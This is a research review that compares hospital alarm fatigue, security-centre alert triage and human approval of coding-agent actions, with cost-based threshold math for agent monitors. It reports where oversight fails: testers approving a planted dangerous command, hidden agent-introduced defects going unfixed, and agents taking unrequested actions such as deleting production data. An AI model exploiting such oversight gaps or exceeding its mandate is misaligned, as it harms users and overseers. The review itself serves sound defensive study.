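The best recent trial that measured a patient outcome tested bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 Australian wards either to reduce these alarms or to eliminate them. Beforehand, a committee of managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days to justify their costs.

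Reducing the alarms narrowly passed this test. The best estimate was 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper confidence limit of 2.00, just below the threshold before rounding. Eliminating the alarms gave an estimate of 0.90 and an upper limit of 3.68, so a harmful increase remained possible. Many wards also did not follow their instructions consistently. Those told to eliminate the alarms did so in only 29 of 45 monthly records, which would tend to make the groups look more alike than they should.

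Large randomised trials of alarm management across several hospitals are rare. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025 and found none. Few of the studies measured patient outcomes. Most reported fewer alarms, but in one the number rose after staff tailored the alarm limits to each patient. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found little direct evidence about how such projects affect nurses' monitoring of patients, or whether the improvements last.

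Better evidence may come from trials that switch only the alerts on or off. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025) describes a plan to fit 200 patients in London with the same sensors and send alerts for only half of them. That would isolate the effect of the alerts, though 200 patients are too few to show much about deaths. Staff responses may also be difficult to measure. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (2026) reports that a plan to record how clinicians responded to alarms was abandoned because the hospital's records weren't accurate or timely enough.

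The hospital studies give strong evidence of how many alarms are useless and fairly good evidence of how to remove them. They give much weaker evidence on whether useless alarms cause nurses to neglect real ones. The larger of the two filmed studies found no short-term effect, and nobody has properly measured whether there is a long-term effect.

### What carries over to agents

The hospital lesson that applies best to agent monitors is to look for the source of the alarms before raising the threshold for everyone. A single patient produced nearly half of the alarms that Drew and colleagues classified, and another produced 211 an hour because nobody had adjusted two settings. A company whose agents trigger thousands of alerts may find that most come from one project or one missing entry in a list of trusted domains. Correcting that source does not reduce detection elsewhere.

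Severity labels should also help, at least for familiar dangers. Reviewers can learn to handle an alert about deleting a production database first, just as nurses learn the alarm sound for asystole (a stopped heart). But asystole is an emergency in almost any patient, while the same command from an agent may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. Even in medicine, labels can stay wrong for decades until someone runs a trial, as happened with extra heartbeats. An agent's new action has no track record, so its label is a guess, whether it comes from the monitor or its designers.

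Alarm delays transfer poorly from hospitals to agent monitors, because a patient's oxygen level often recovers by itself within 20 seconds, while a deleted branch doesn't. A company could hold a risky action until someone has reviewed it, but that makes the agent wait without reducing the number of alerts. Delaying an alert to see what the agent does next makes more sense for actions that are easy to undo.

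Patients are also easier to check than agents. Drew and colleagues' annotators agreed on 95% of the alarms that two of them classified, and they could settle 94% of all cases from the heart signals alone. Reviewers of agents have no equivalent signal. In the airline case, the benchmark's designers and Anthropic, in its documents, disagreed about whether upgrading a ticket to get around the rules was acceptable, even though the whole conversation was available.

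Hospitals find out about many of the emergencies that their monitors miss. Staff learn of a cardiac arrest whether or not the alarm sounded, so a hospital that loosens its alarm limits can compare the number of arrests before and after the change. If an AI agent leaks a file and the monitor raises no alert, the company may never know. To get a comparable check, it would have to plant test cases or audit a random sample of unflagged actions.

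The biggest difference between hospital alarms and agent alerts is in what reviewers learn from the ones they dismiss. A nurse who has answered 50 harmless alarms from one child can use what they learned about that child to judge the next alarm. Dismissing 50 alerts about an agent's routine file edits gives a reviewer very little help with the 51st if the agent has just done something for the first time.

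## Evidence from security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts are a better comparison than nurses for the people who review AI agents, because most of what the analysts see comes from legitimate work that keeps changing.

### From junior to senior analysts

Intrusion detectors, antivirus programs and other tools raise the alerts. Central software collects them, combines related ones and ranks the results. A junior (tier 1) analyst takes an alert from the queue and decides whether it might be a real threat. According to *Ask Me Anything* (2017), tier 1 analysts usually have little or no authority to act on a threat, so they open a case and pass it to tier 2. Tier 2 analysts investigate the case, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attacks that raised no alert.

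An alert can get lost at any of these steps. In 2013 attackers stole credit card data from the retailer Target, although a new detector had found their malware. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount that Target's Bangalore SOC escalated the alert but its Minneapolis SOC ignored it. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alert, but they are guessing about a single case.

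Junior analysts can also escalate too much. Some interviewees said that analysts in SOCs serving outside customers report almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. This loose criterion protects the junior analyst but passes the false alarms to someone else.

### Correct alerts with innocent explanations

Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors raise an overwhelming number of alerts. But analysts in another team's 2019 interview study hadn't considered false positives a significant problem. To resolve the contradiction, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs.

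One lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". When they asked what the term meant, interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which the tool reports a security event that never happened, from what one incident responder called benign triggers, in which the rule works as designed but "the circumstances are completely legitimate". For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps for an old system. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers.

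It isn't always clear whether an alert is a benign trigger or a false alarm. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The alert could be called a benign trigger because the words matched the rule, or a false alarm because nobody had sent a database command.

Two other cases most resemble an agent doing something new for a good reason. Analysts at one SOC noticed a flood of unusual network traffic that even the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them. Elsewhere, analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company. In both cases the analysts were right to notice the change, but they couldn't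 have known from the traffic alone that it was harmless. Similarly, if a user asks an agent to move a database to a new server, the reason for the unfamiliar connection is in the request, not the command.

The Java alerts are a weaker parallel because they recur. An analyst can assess the alert once and write an exception, whereas an agent in an unforeseen situation may need a different exception every time.

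Alahmadi and colleagues base the claim that benign triggers are the majority on the impressions of a few interviewees, mostly at European security companies, not on a count of alerts.

### Four years of alerts from one centre

For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022, and the centre's reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years. Eleven of those attacks fell within the period the alerts cover.

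From 2020 the centre automatically blocked the sources of the most obvious attacks. This dealt with 45% of alerts but still left about 13,800 a day for a SOC of nine people. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
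| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

They counted an alert as a benign trigger only if they had clear evidence, so the true share may be higher. But their category is broader than the one in the interviews, because it includes 2.55 million alerts about failures in the monitoring tool's own logging, which don't resemble an attack. Without those, benign triggers would make up about 31% of all alerts.

About 2.5 million more came from outside testers working for the centre, who were checking for a single software flaw in early 2022. Those tests and the logging failures together account for about 70% of the benign triggers, so a few sources produced most of the useless alerts, as in the hospital studies.

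Even the SOC did not know about some of the legitimate activity. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking and had never documented.

The figure of 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the base-rate problem is a share of alerts, which is a poor guide to the number of attacks because one attack can produce a thousand alerts. The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one. In November 2021, that attacker got into a server through a database account with no password and began using the server to scan other machines. Without the alerts from this attack, about one alert in a million would have pointed to a successful attack.

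Network alerts also missed some real attacks. They revealed 7 of the 11, and account owners, administrators or other tools discovered the other 4. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65%. Most of the useful alerts came after the break-in, when the attacker started scanning or guessing passwords. Attackers who only stole a few credentials or sent a few phishing emails triggered no relevant alerts.

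Unusual combinations of alerts may be a better sign of an attack. Yang and colleagues scored each computer by how rare its alerts were on a given day, and all three attacks they could test were outliers. But three attacks are too few to set a threshold, and a computer with a new legitimate job might score just as high.

In the November attack, the first alert came two minutes after the break-in, but no analyst cut off the server until 07:11. Thin staffing explains the delay at least as well as alert fatigue does. The SOC has fewer people at night, and across the 20 years of reports, staff discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. The data also don't record which alerts analysts opened or how long they spent on them.

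### An experiment that varied the share of false alarms

Layman and Roden (2023) ran the most direct causal test, reported in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers at a university in North Carolina to one of two groups, and later discarded one person's data. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant cities within a short time. Volunteers could consult a playbook with typical travel times and the risk level of each city. They chose whether to escalate each alert and never learned whether they had been right.

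Half the alerts were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other. These are shares of alerts, although Layman and Roden call them false-alarm rates. Most of the false alerts were benign triggers, such as a login that appeared to come from another country because an employee was using a private network service.

| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts in the set | 25 | 7 |
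| Median share of real alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in detection was not. Layman and Roden conclude that analysts would be much more accurate with a detector whose alerts were false only half the time.

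Real alerts were scarce enough in the second group to explain its lower precision, so the drop doesn't show that people judged worse. The published averages imply that the first group escalated 78% of real alerts and about 28% of false ones. At those rates, the second group would have escalated 5.5 of its 7 real alerts and 12 of its 43 false ones, for a precision of 31%. Its actual median was slightly better, at 33%. Senior analysts would still receive more false alerts, because fewer of the alerts were real.

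The slowdown is harder to interpret. Volunteers in the second group took 21.4 seconds per alert, compared with 15.6 in the first. They may have checked more carefully because they trusted the detector less, or false alerts may take longer to judge. If a false alert took 24 seconds and a real one 8, the difference in the mix of alerts would account for the whole gap. The paper doesn't give separate times for false and real alerts.

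The experiment also does not rule out harm to detection. The second group escalated a mean of 69% of real alerts, against 78% in the first group. The rough 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a gain of 3 percentage points to a loss of 21. The set contained only seven real alerts, so each one a person missed lowered their score by about 14 points.

The volunteers came largely from university courses and mailing lists, saw only one kind of alert, and finished within an hour, so the experiment couldn't have shown an effect that builds up over months of pointless alerts. The false alert rate in real SOCs can also be far higher than 86%. Layman and Roden mention an earlier experiment with phishing emails in which detection suffered only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

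### Right answers without reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe on six of that SOC's past alerts, two of which were real threats. Each analyst had half an hour to judge all six and write down their reasons. They had their usual tools but couldn't consult one another.

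They judged 60 of the 72 cases (83%) correctly, but they gave a valid explanation of what had caused the alert for only 22 of those 60.

Dismissing every case would have scored 67%, which makes the analysts' 83% less impressive. They did recognise the real threats in 19 of 24 answers, so they weren't dismissing everything. The paper classifies one case, a burst of Windows connection checks, as a false alarm, but in a footnote it classifies the same case as a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%.

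The gap between judging a case correctly and being able to explain the judgement was widest for outgoing traffic that a firewall rule allowed for software developers. Eleven of the 12 analysts got this case right, but only one could explain why, and some said the traffic just felt normal. That feeling may be reliable for traffic an analyst has seen for years. But a reviewer who relies on it to judge an agent's new action has the same weakness as a monitor that measures distance from a baseline.

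All 12 analysts correctly dismissed a scheduled scan for security flaws, and eight could say why. The SOC's equipment database listed the scanner, which tied the suspicious behaviour to a known purpose. In other cases analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database, and they hadn't found it in the time available. For agents, this suggests putting the user's request and the relevant policy next to the alert so the reviewer doesn't have to look for them.

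Some analysts may have understood more than they managed to write in about five minutes per case. They also knew that researchers were testing them, so their answers can't show how carefully they would read the 300th alert of an ordinary week.

### Measured behaviour and analysts' accounts

The belief that SOC analysts ignore alerts because so many are useless is based mainly on what analysts say. Moosmann and colleagues found 55 papers with user studies related to their question. Of these, 34 used interviews, 9 used questionnaires, and only 7 had people carry out a practical exercise in the field.

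Interviews are good evidence of frustration. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said they couldn't respect a detector that gave no usable reason for its alerts. Ndichu and colleagues go further and write that analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming by severity. They cite the same interviews, so this claim about behaviour rests on people's descriptions of it.

Researchers have measured how many alerts arrive, what causes many of them, how often attacks trigger no network alert, and how well small groups judge alerts in a test. None of the studies above tracked whether analysts opened fewer alerts, or read them less carefully, after a run of useless ones. The SOC evidence on this point is weaker than the hospital evidence, which includes video of nurses at work.

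Industry reports describe growing backlogs of uninvestigated alerts. A company that sells triage software benefits when its report gives a high figure. Survey respondents may also estimate how many alerts go unread rather than count them.

### What automated triage has achieved

Many researchers have tried to reduce analysts' workload by having software sort the alerts first. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 such studies and found that only 9 had evidence from a working SOC. One of these, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of alerts so an analyst can label a whole group at once, and it cut the workload by about 90%. Another system reduced false positives by 53%, though some of its developers also co-wrote the survey. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment.

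In a trial with 149 novices, those using Microsoft's security assistant worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. But Microsoft was testing its own product, and the participants knew whether they had the assistant.

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a system used at the security company Sophos, where two of them work. The system predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, mainly from how often analysts have recently investigated similar ones. If the predicted chance is below a threshold, it closes the alert. Over six months, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them.

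To check for mistakes, the system sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed. Turcotte and colleagues used this sample to estimate a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. The sample also stops the system from learning from its own decisions. But analysts' judgements serve as both the training data and the test. If analysts habitually dismiss some kind of real attack, the system will learn to do the same and the check won't reveal it.

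Language models have produced mixed results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 correctly sorted 98% of the alerts from one public dataset and 34 of 35 from another. Its one error on the second dataset was to miss one of only five attacks.

In a test reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack, so 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught disappeared from the analysts' queue. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that automated triage has not reliably kept both missed attacks and needless escalations low.

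Systems that learn from earlier decisions have particular trouble with unfamiliar alerts. Turcotte and colleagues also ran DeepCASE on a public dataset of simulated attacks. It left some 8,600 of about 127,000 alerts unscored because it lacked confidence or had seen nothing similar enough. Three quarters of the unscored alerts were malicious, so they were well worth reading.

That proportion probably wouldn't hold for agents. The simulation covered only three weeks, and its alerts were much less varied than those at Sophos, so it contained little new legitimate work that could be confused with an attack. Agents in unforeseen situations would produce a lot of such work. If the software passed every unfamiliar case to a person, reviewers would see fewer alerts, but a larger share would be cases that past experience helps them least to judge.

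## Evidence from people approving AI agents' actions

People who use coding agents are reviewers too. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Most of these permission prompts concern harmless work. Researchers can plant a dangerous command among the prompts to see whether the user approves it, a test that would be hard to do with hospital patients.

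### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

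The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's monitor, which checks whether what the user said authorizes an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table is calculated from those totals and the published disagreements.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
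| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the monitor disagreed on 806 commands, and the monitor was right about 800 of them. A tester would also have added little as a second check behind the monitor. Testers blocked only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the monitor wrongly let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise.

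These figures cover misses but not false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary prompts the testers refused. Without that number, nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity. The omission matters less for the monitor, which had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% in separate tests on everyday work. An independent group should repeat the experiment, because Anthropic was testing its own product and doesn't list the commands.

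### How much fatigue explains

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the pattern expected from alert fatigue. The monitor's rate stayed flat.

Other effects could produce the same decline. After 50 prompts, a tester has been working longer and has also learned that dangerous commands are rare. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts first may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Comparing early and late refusal rates for ordinary prompts would help show whether the testers' criterion or sensitivity had changed.

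Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain little of the overall failure. If testers had blocked the command at the early rate of 17% throughout, 179 would have blocked it instead of 143. The extra 36 are about 4% of the 910 who approved it. Fatigue would not explain the other 874 approvals unless testers had already become much less careful within the first few prompts.

### Why testers approved the command early on

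Testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve". In the user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, though people probably overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default.

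If earlier harmless prompts created this habit, it is also alert fatigue that built up over months instead of during one session. Comparing the testers with people who had never used a coding agent would help measure it. Anthropic doesn't report how much experience its testers had.

The stakes were also low because nobody's own code was at risk, and a paid tester who wants to finish has little reason to stop over a strange command. Anthropic has some evidence from real work, though it measures something different. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

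People do let harmful actions through when the stakes are real. But users chose their own approval mode, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure what share of dangerous commands people approve in practice.

Some testers may not have understood the command. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in one place and paid developers in another, so it is unclear how well they knew shell commands. In a related study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

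Finally, approval prompts may give reviewers too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some involving both.

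Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give approvers better information. In their main example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices several steps earlier. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the file's history.

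The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which were malicious. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
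| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Sensitivity, calculated with the usual formula, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the last design. Reviewers also became more willing to refuse and took twice as long. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of malicious requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game whose players caught about two thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays. The comparison is loose because the commands differed between these studies. People playing a game about threats also expect to see some, and the volunteers saw a malicious request half the time, whereas Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect the single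 dangerous command.

That suggests many of them could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it. Habit, low stakes and the rarity of real cases probably explain more of the early failures than lack of knowledge does, although no experiment has separated their effects.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rise could mean that users have become less careful, or that the agent now proposes fewer commands worth refusing.

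A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user reviews actions carefully, because most actions are safe. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts ask for something unacceptable. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and approve 99.9%. Now suppose two users each refuse 300 prompts, so both approve 97%. One refuses all 10 unacceptable actions, along with 290 harmless commands that weren't what they wanted, while the other refuses at random and will usually stop none of the 10. Telling these users apart would require a planted test or a later audit.

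By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, which outline the work the agent intends to do. A general unwillingness to read or refuse therefore can't fully explain the 97%.

The contrast doesn't show how many commands a careful user would refuse, though. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it. A plan also contains more to object to. If it combines 16 decisions and a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one independently, the chance of rejecting the plan is:

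1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

The same level of care could therefore produce both figures. Anthropic also doesn't report whether people notice a dangerous step within a plan, so the 39% is weak evidence that reviewing plans is safer.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted.

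Automatic approval could be rising because people stop checking after hundreds of sessions without a disaster. Anthropic favours another explanation, that users move from approving each action to supervising the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, the extra interruptions are a sign that people are still watching.

Interviews make the second reading plausible. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identified four ways in which developers oversee agents, including watching them live and reviewing their work afterwards. Approving every command is therefore only one way to stay in control. However, 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same company, and most of their tasks were small.

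The reasons for interrupting give less support. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous. People mostly seem to interrupt to get the work done properly, though a correction can also prevent harm.

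Some of the rise in interruptions may also come from users interrupting the agent where they would previously have refused a prompt. A user who sees three prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them will stop the agent in about 9% of turns without interrupting it. After turning the prompts off, that user can object only by interrupting. An interruption also comes after the agent has started acting, which may be too late to prevent a deletion. In the longest-running 0.1% of turns, the agent worked for more than 45 minutes, and nobody knows how much of that time people spent watching. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues admitted to scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

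Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users also started with manual approval because it was the default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. There may also be a selection effect, because users who reached 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so those users had to average about five sessions a day.

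Dissanayake and colleagues tested more directly how well people supervise an agent. Their agent's edits went straight into the file, and participants could then read the code, test it or ask questions. Participants had to get the code through automatic checks, which didn't detect the hidden defects. They fixed only 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

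Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed, which is weak evidence against the idea that regular users become skilled supervisors. But the study had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also measured how people handled faulty code rather than harmful actions.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but a single correct task may have been enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people.

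To test whether users become less careful with experience or just change how they supervise, researchers could plant a harmful action in the middle of a long run and record how often new and experienced users stop it in time. If experienced users are still supervising, they should stop it at least as often as newcomers who approve each action.

### Unrequested and unusual actions

When an agent meets an unforeseen situation, a reviewer must also recognise legitimate actions that look strange. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closest to testing this. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's stated goals, and seven went beyond them.

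Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven. But the rate depended heavily on the action.

| Unrequested action | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 of 34 |
| Buy travel insurance for $12 | 12 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

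The airport call was unrequested but nearly harmless, so approving it was reasonable. Excluding it lowers the approval rate to 32% across the other six actions. Even those approvals aren't clearly mistakes, because the reviewer was playing the person whose permission the assistant needed, so agreeing to buy insurance, for example, authorised the purchase. Yan's figures therefore measure how willing people were to extend the task, as well as how carefully they read.

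Another group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about four categories of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Fewer prompts evidently didn't guarantee closer review. But the comparison is uneven, because this group saw only the actions covered by their own "ask" rules. Eighteen actions are also too few to test for fatigue.

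Most other studies use errors or attacks as test items. Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Are You Sure?* (2026) that only 8.6% of participants who had seen just a general warning at the start noticed their agent's misbehaviour. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for mistakes in the record of an agent's work. A new layout helped them find errors faster, but according to Hossain and colleagues, it also increased false confidence. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a quarter of the permission questions included data the task didn't need. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) oversaw agents on deceptive interfaces.

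None of these studies deliberately included legitimate but unusual actions and measured how often people refused them. The game unintentionally comes close to such a test, because players disputed several of its answers. In one case, the agent wanted to read a settings file. According to scalex.dev, this is risky if the developer keeps passwords there and much less risky otherwise, but nothing in the prompt showed whether the developer did.

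Reviewers' false-alarm rate on new kinds of work is therefore unknown. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% said they check unexpected requests more closely, and 67% said they are less likely to approve one that doesn't fit the task. If they behave as they say, they may scrutinize unusual actions better than routine ones, but they may also refuse good solutions that they don't understand. The overall approval rate could easily stay high even if they often did so. For example, if 5% of prompts concerned new but legitimate actions, and users refused 40% of those and 1% of everything else, they would still approve 97% of prompts.

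## Choosing a threshold from costs, budgets and data

We assume for now that reviewers judge every alert correctly, however many they receive. Real reviewers don't, but the assumption makes it easier to see where to set a threshold. The best threshold then depends on how bad each kind of error is, or on how many reviews the company can afford. Either way, translating these into a threshold score requires past cases that resemble future ones, and agents in unforeseen situations provide few of them.

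### The price of each error

Let p be the probability that an action is unacceptable. An alert on an acceptable action costs C_false, which covers the reviewer's time and the user's delay. Silence about an unacceptable action costs C_miss. On average:

- raising an alert costs (1 − p) × C_false
- staying silent costs p × C_miss

The alert is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

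p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2%. (Reviewing a correct alert takes time too. Subtracting that time from C_miss turns this rule into the earlier condition for a worthwhile review, pB > c.)

The cutoff depends on how much a bad action would cost. Say a review costs $5. If the action would overwrite a scratch file worth $5, the monitor should raise an alert only when the action is more than 50% likely to be bad. For a deleted branch that would take $250 of work to restore, the cutoff is 2%. For a customer database worth $500,000, it is 0.001%, so almost any doubt justifies a review.

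To use this rule, a company needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the actions given a 2% probability turn out to be unacceptable. Many monitors' scores aren't calibrated. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, and it gives a new action a 90% probability of being unacceptable, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 real actions is unacceptable, the true odds are 9 to 9,999, or about 0.09%. That is far below the 2% cutoff, so the monitor should not raise an alert.

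The correction is easy if the base rate is known, but in Anthropic's search for serious incidents, that rate varied about 2,500-fold depending on which transcripts were chosen.

The company also has to agree on the costs, and the answer is sensitive to them. Take the earlier bell curves, with averages of 0 and 2, and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. On these curves, a score of t is e^(2t − 2) times as likely to come from an unacceptable action as from an acceptable one. If a miss costs r times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is:

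t = 1 + ½ ln(9,999 / r)

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.65 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 500 | 2.50 | 0.6% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 1.35 | 9% | 26% |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 42% | 4% |

At a ratio of 50, this monitor's best threshold misses 95% of unacceptable actions, because catching more would add more in false-alarm costs than it saved. Two managers whose estimates of the cost of a leak differ tenfold will want very different monitors.

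Reviewers and users know how much an interruption disrupts their work, while the owners of the data and systems know how much harm a miss would do, so neither group should set both costs alone. Someone accountable for both interruptions and misses should settle the figures, preferably before seeing which threshold they produce. The Australian trial of bed alarms is a good model, because a committee of managers and clinicians voted beforehand on how many falls the alarms had to prevent. Some harms, such as a leaked medical record, are hard to put a figure on. Gao's paper on alarm policies includes a cost formula, but Gao didn't measure the cost of reviews or blocked actions, and so used a fixed budget of false alarms in the experiments.

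### A fixed budget of false alarms

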